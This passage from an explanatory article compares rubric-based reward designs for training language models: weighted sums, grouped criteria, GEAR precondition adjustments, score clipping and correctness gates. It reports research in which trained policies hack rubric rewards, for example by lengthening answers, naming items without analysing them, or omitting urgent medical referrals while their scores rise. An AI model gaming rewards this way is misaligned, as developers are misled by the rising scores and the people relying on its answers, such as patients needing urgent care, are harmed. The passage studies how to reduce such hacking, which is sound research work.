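| **Two groups, each all or nothing** | 9 in total | **0.56** | **0.44** |

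B has the higher weighted sum even though it omits the only urgent advice. Giving that advice a weight above 4 would reverse the result, but adding more easy criteria to the rubric could put B ahead again.

In the last row, the first two criteria form one group and the other four form another. An answer earns a group's full weight if it meets every criterion in the group, and nothing otherwise. B's explanation of the risk now earns nothing without the advice to seek care.

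Grouping also changes how much reward a policy gains by learning a behavior. Suppose a policy recommends urgent care in 10% of its answers and, independently, explains the risk in 50%. Learning to explain the risk every time would add 2/9 × 0.5, or about 0.11, to its average reward under the weighted sum. With groups, it would add 5/9 × 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.03, because the explanation counts only in the 10% of answers that also recommend urgent care.

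### A test on medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this effect in training. Its main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with rubrics, using the same criteria and training algorithm throughout and varying only how the verdicts were converted into a reward. A judge model not used in training then graded the policies on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in text.

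| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. A developer tracking only the usual score would have seen an improvement. Two judge models were given the answers without any rubric, and they preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of pairs.

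After training, the policy's answers were four times as long. When asked about a baby with a fever, it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved them, so length doesn't explain the fall in quality.

In a test on the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore drop the recommendation, add a name and still get a higher reward.

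Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. ProRubric, the paper's own method, also rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. The policy scored 10.8 points higher than with the weighted sum, but still well below the untrained model. ProRubric still adds up the groups' weights, so success in one group can make up for failure in another.

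A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3, and one rating for the whole list did as well as ProRubric itself, so strictness doesn't seem to be what helped. In the better rewards, the judge doesn't score each criterion separately. The changes that reduced hacking therefore also left developers with fewer separate verdicts to inspect, which is a difficulty for people who favor rewards with visible parts.

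The result varies by subject. After training on weighted sums, appropriateness also fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but it rose by 16.0 in writing, and the paper has no full explanation for this. A judge model gave the grades, so practising doctors might find a smaller or larger loss.

### Credit without its precondition

Some criteria should count only if another one holds. An answer shouldn't earn credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong, and it shouldn't lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer if it gives no medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, describe how a weighted sum counts such criteria anyway. Their remedy, GEAR, has a language model mark which criteria depend on which, and then reduces the credit for a criterion when its precondition probably fails:

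adjusted credit = judge's score × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

Here *q* is the probability that the precondition holds, and *λ* is the share of credit that remains if it doesn't. GEAR sets *λ* to 0.6 for a weak precondition, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply without it. Suppose a judge gives an answer 0.9 for its use of evidence but a 10% chance of having its facts right. If having the facts right is a strong precondition, the credit for evidence falls to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

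With GEAR, two policies averaged 72.6 and 73.9 on benchmarks in medicine, writing and law, compared with 66.4 and 66.6 with a weighted sum. Withholding all credit whenever a precondition failed gave only 64.0 and 64.1. Lv and colleagues attribute these lower scores to mistakes by the judge, since one wrong verdict can remove credit that an answer deserves.

GEAR cut credit and penalties given without a valid precondition by 96.5%. It also cut valid credit, keeping 27% of it by the team's automatic measure and 65% in cases that people had labelled. Higher benchmark scores are weak evidence against hacking because they come from rubrics, and coverage rose in the medical experiment too. A blind comparison is more convincing evidence. People preferred the GEAR policy's answers in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties, though they judged how well answers fitted the rubric and weren't experts checking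 facts.

### Criteria with unequal gaps

Equally weighted criteria can have unequal influence, because a judge's scores may separate responses much more widely on some criteria than on others. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study judges whose score is log P(Yes) − log P(No). They measure each criterion's gap, the average score on that criterion for responses that meet it minus the average for those that don't.

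Suppose a judge gives 18 or −12 for meeting or missing one criterion, and 4 or −4 for each of three others. A response that meets only the first scores 18 − 12 = 6 in total. A response that meets only the other three scores −12 + 12 = 0 and loses, although it meets more criteria.

Rescaling the scores so that every gap is equal made rankings worse. With one judge, the share of response groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the rescaling used the correct labels. Dividing by a small gap also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion.

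Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores. For each prompt, their method splits the judge's scores into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and moves any score outside those two values to the nearer one. In the example, the limits are −4 and 4, so the totals become −8 and 8, and the response that meets three criteria scores higher. This raised the share of correctly ordered groups to 77.2%. Policies trained with the method averaged 52.2 on WritingBench, compared with 45.8 for the raw sum and 43.3 before training.

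These are gains in ranking and writing quality, and the experiments don't measure hacking. Limiting extreme scores should reduce how much a policy can gain from one criterion with a large gap. But the method treats a response as better if it meets more criteria, so several easy criteria can still outweigh an essential one.

### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct

A gate makes one reward depend on another. For a mathematics problem, a developer can reward conciseness and good reasoning only when the final answer is right:

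reward = correctness × (1 + reasoning quality + conciseness)

Correctness is 1 or 0 and gates the length reward, so a short wrong answer earns nothing for being short. Jang and colleagues trained one policy with a gate like this to compare with GDPO, which adds the rewards even when the answer is wrong. Under equal weights, GDPO lost 15 points of accuracy, which they consider consistent with hacking the length reward. The gated policy kept 70% of the best specialist's gain in accuracy and 49% of the conciseness specialist's gain in brevity. Its accuracy was about 2 points above the starting model's. GDPO also normalises its rewards, so the gate may not account for the whole difference.

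The gate is reliable here because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem. A gate on honesty or safety would usually depend on a learned score, and a policy that exploited errors in that score would receive the other rewards as well. A policy also learns nothing from a problem when all its answers are wrong, because the gate gives them all zero reward.

### Policies trained on split and single rewards

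Few published experiments train some policies on split rewards and others on a single reward, then check both for reward hacking. NVIDIA's yes/no principles and VL-MDR's named objectives were each compared with a single-score model in policy training, but those comparisons measured the quality of the finished policies, not whether the reward had stopped tracking that quality.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained several reward models of the same size, including a single-score model, ODIN, and an average of a single-score model with a separate model that predicts HelpSteer2's ratings. They used each to train a small policy and to pick the best of up to 405 answers. The prompts came from a different source than the reward models' training data, which makes hacking more likely. They used a larger reward model, trained on data from the same source as the prompts, as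 a substitute for human judgment. They counted it as hacking when a policy's own reward rose while the larger model's score fell.

ODIN's policy got worse by this standard during reinforcement learning, so removing length alone wasn't enough. The average of the two models did better, and the larger model's score rose steadily. But the average did worse than the single-score model at picking the best of many answers. The team blames this on the weak model of the separate ratings.

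Their joint model did best in both tests, and its single score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the ratings. The ratings seem to have helped by improving what the network learned, so a developer could get the benefit without including them in the reward.

The ratings covered only responses that also appeared in the preference pairs, so the joint model was trained on no additional text. It did have additional labels, however, and an overall rating alone might have helped as much, as with its gains on RewardBench. The experiment also used a policy with only 2 billion parameters. The larger reward model may share faults with the smaller ones, in which case some hacking would have gone unnoticed.
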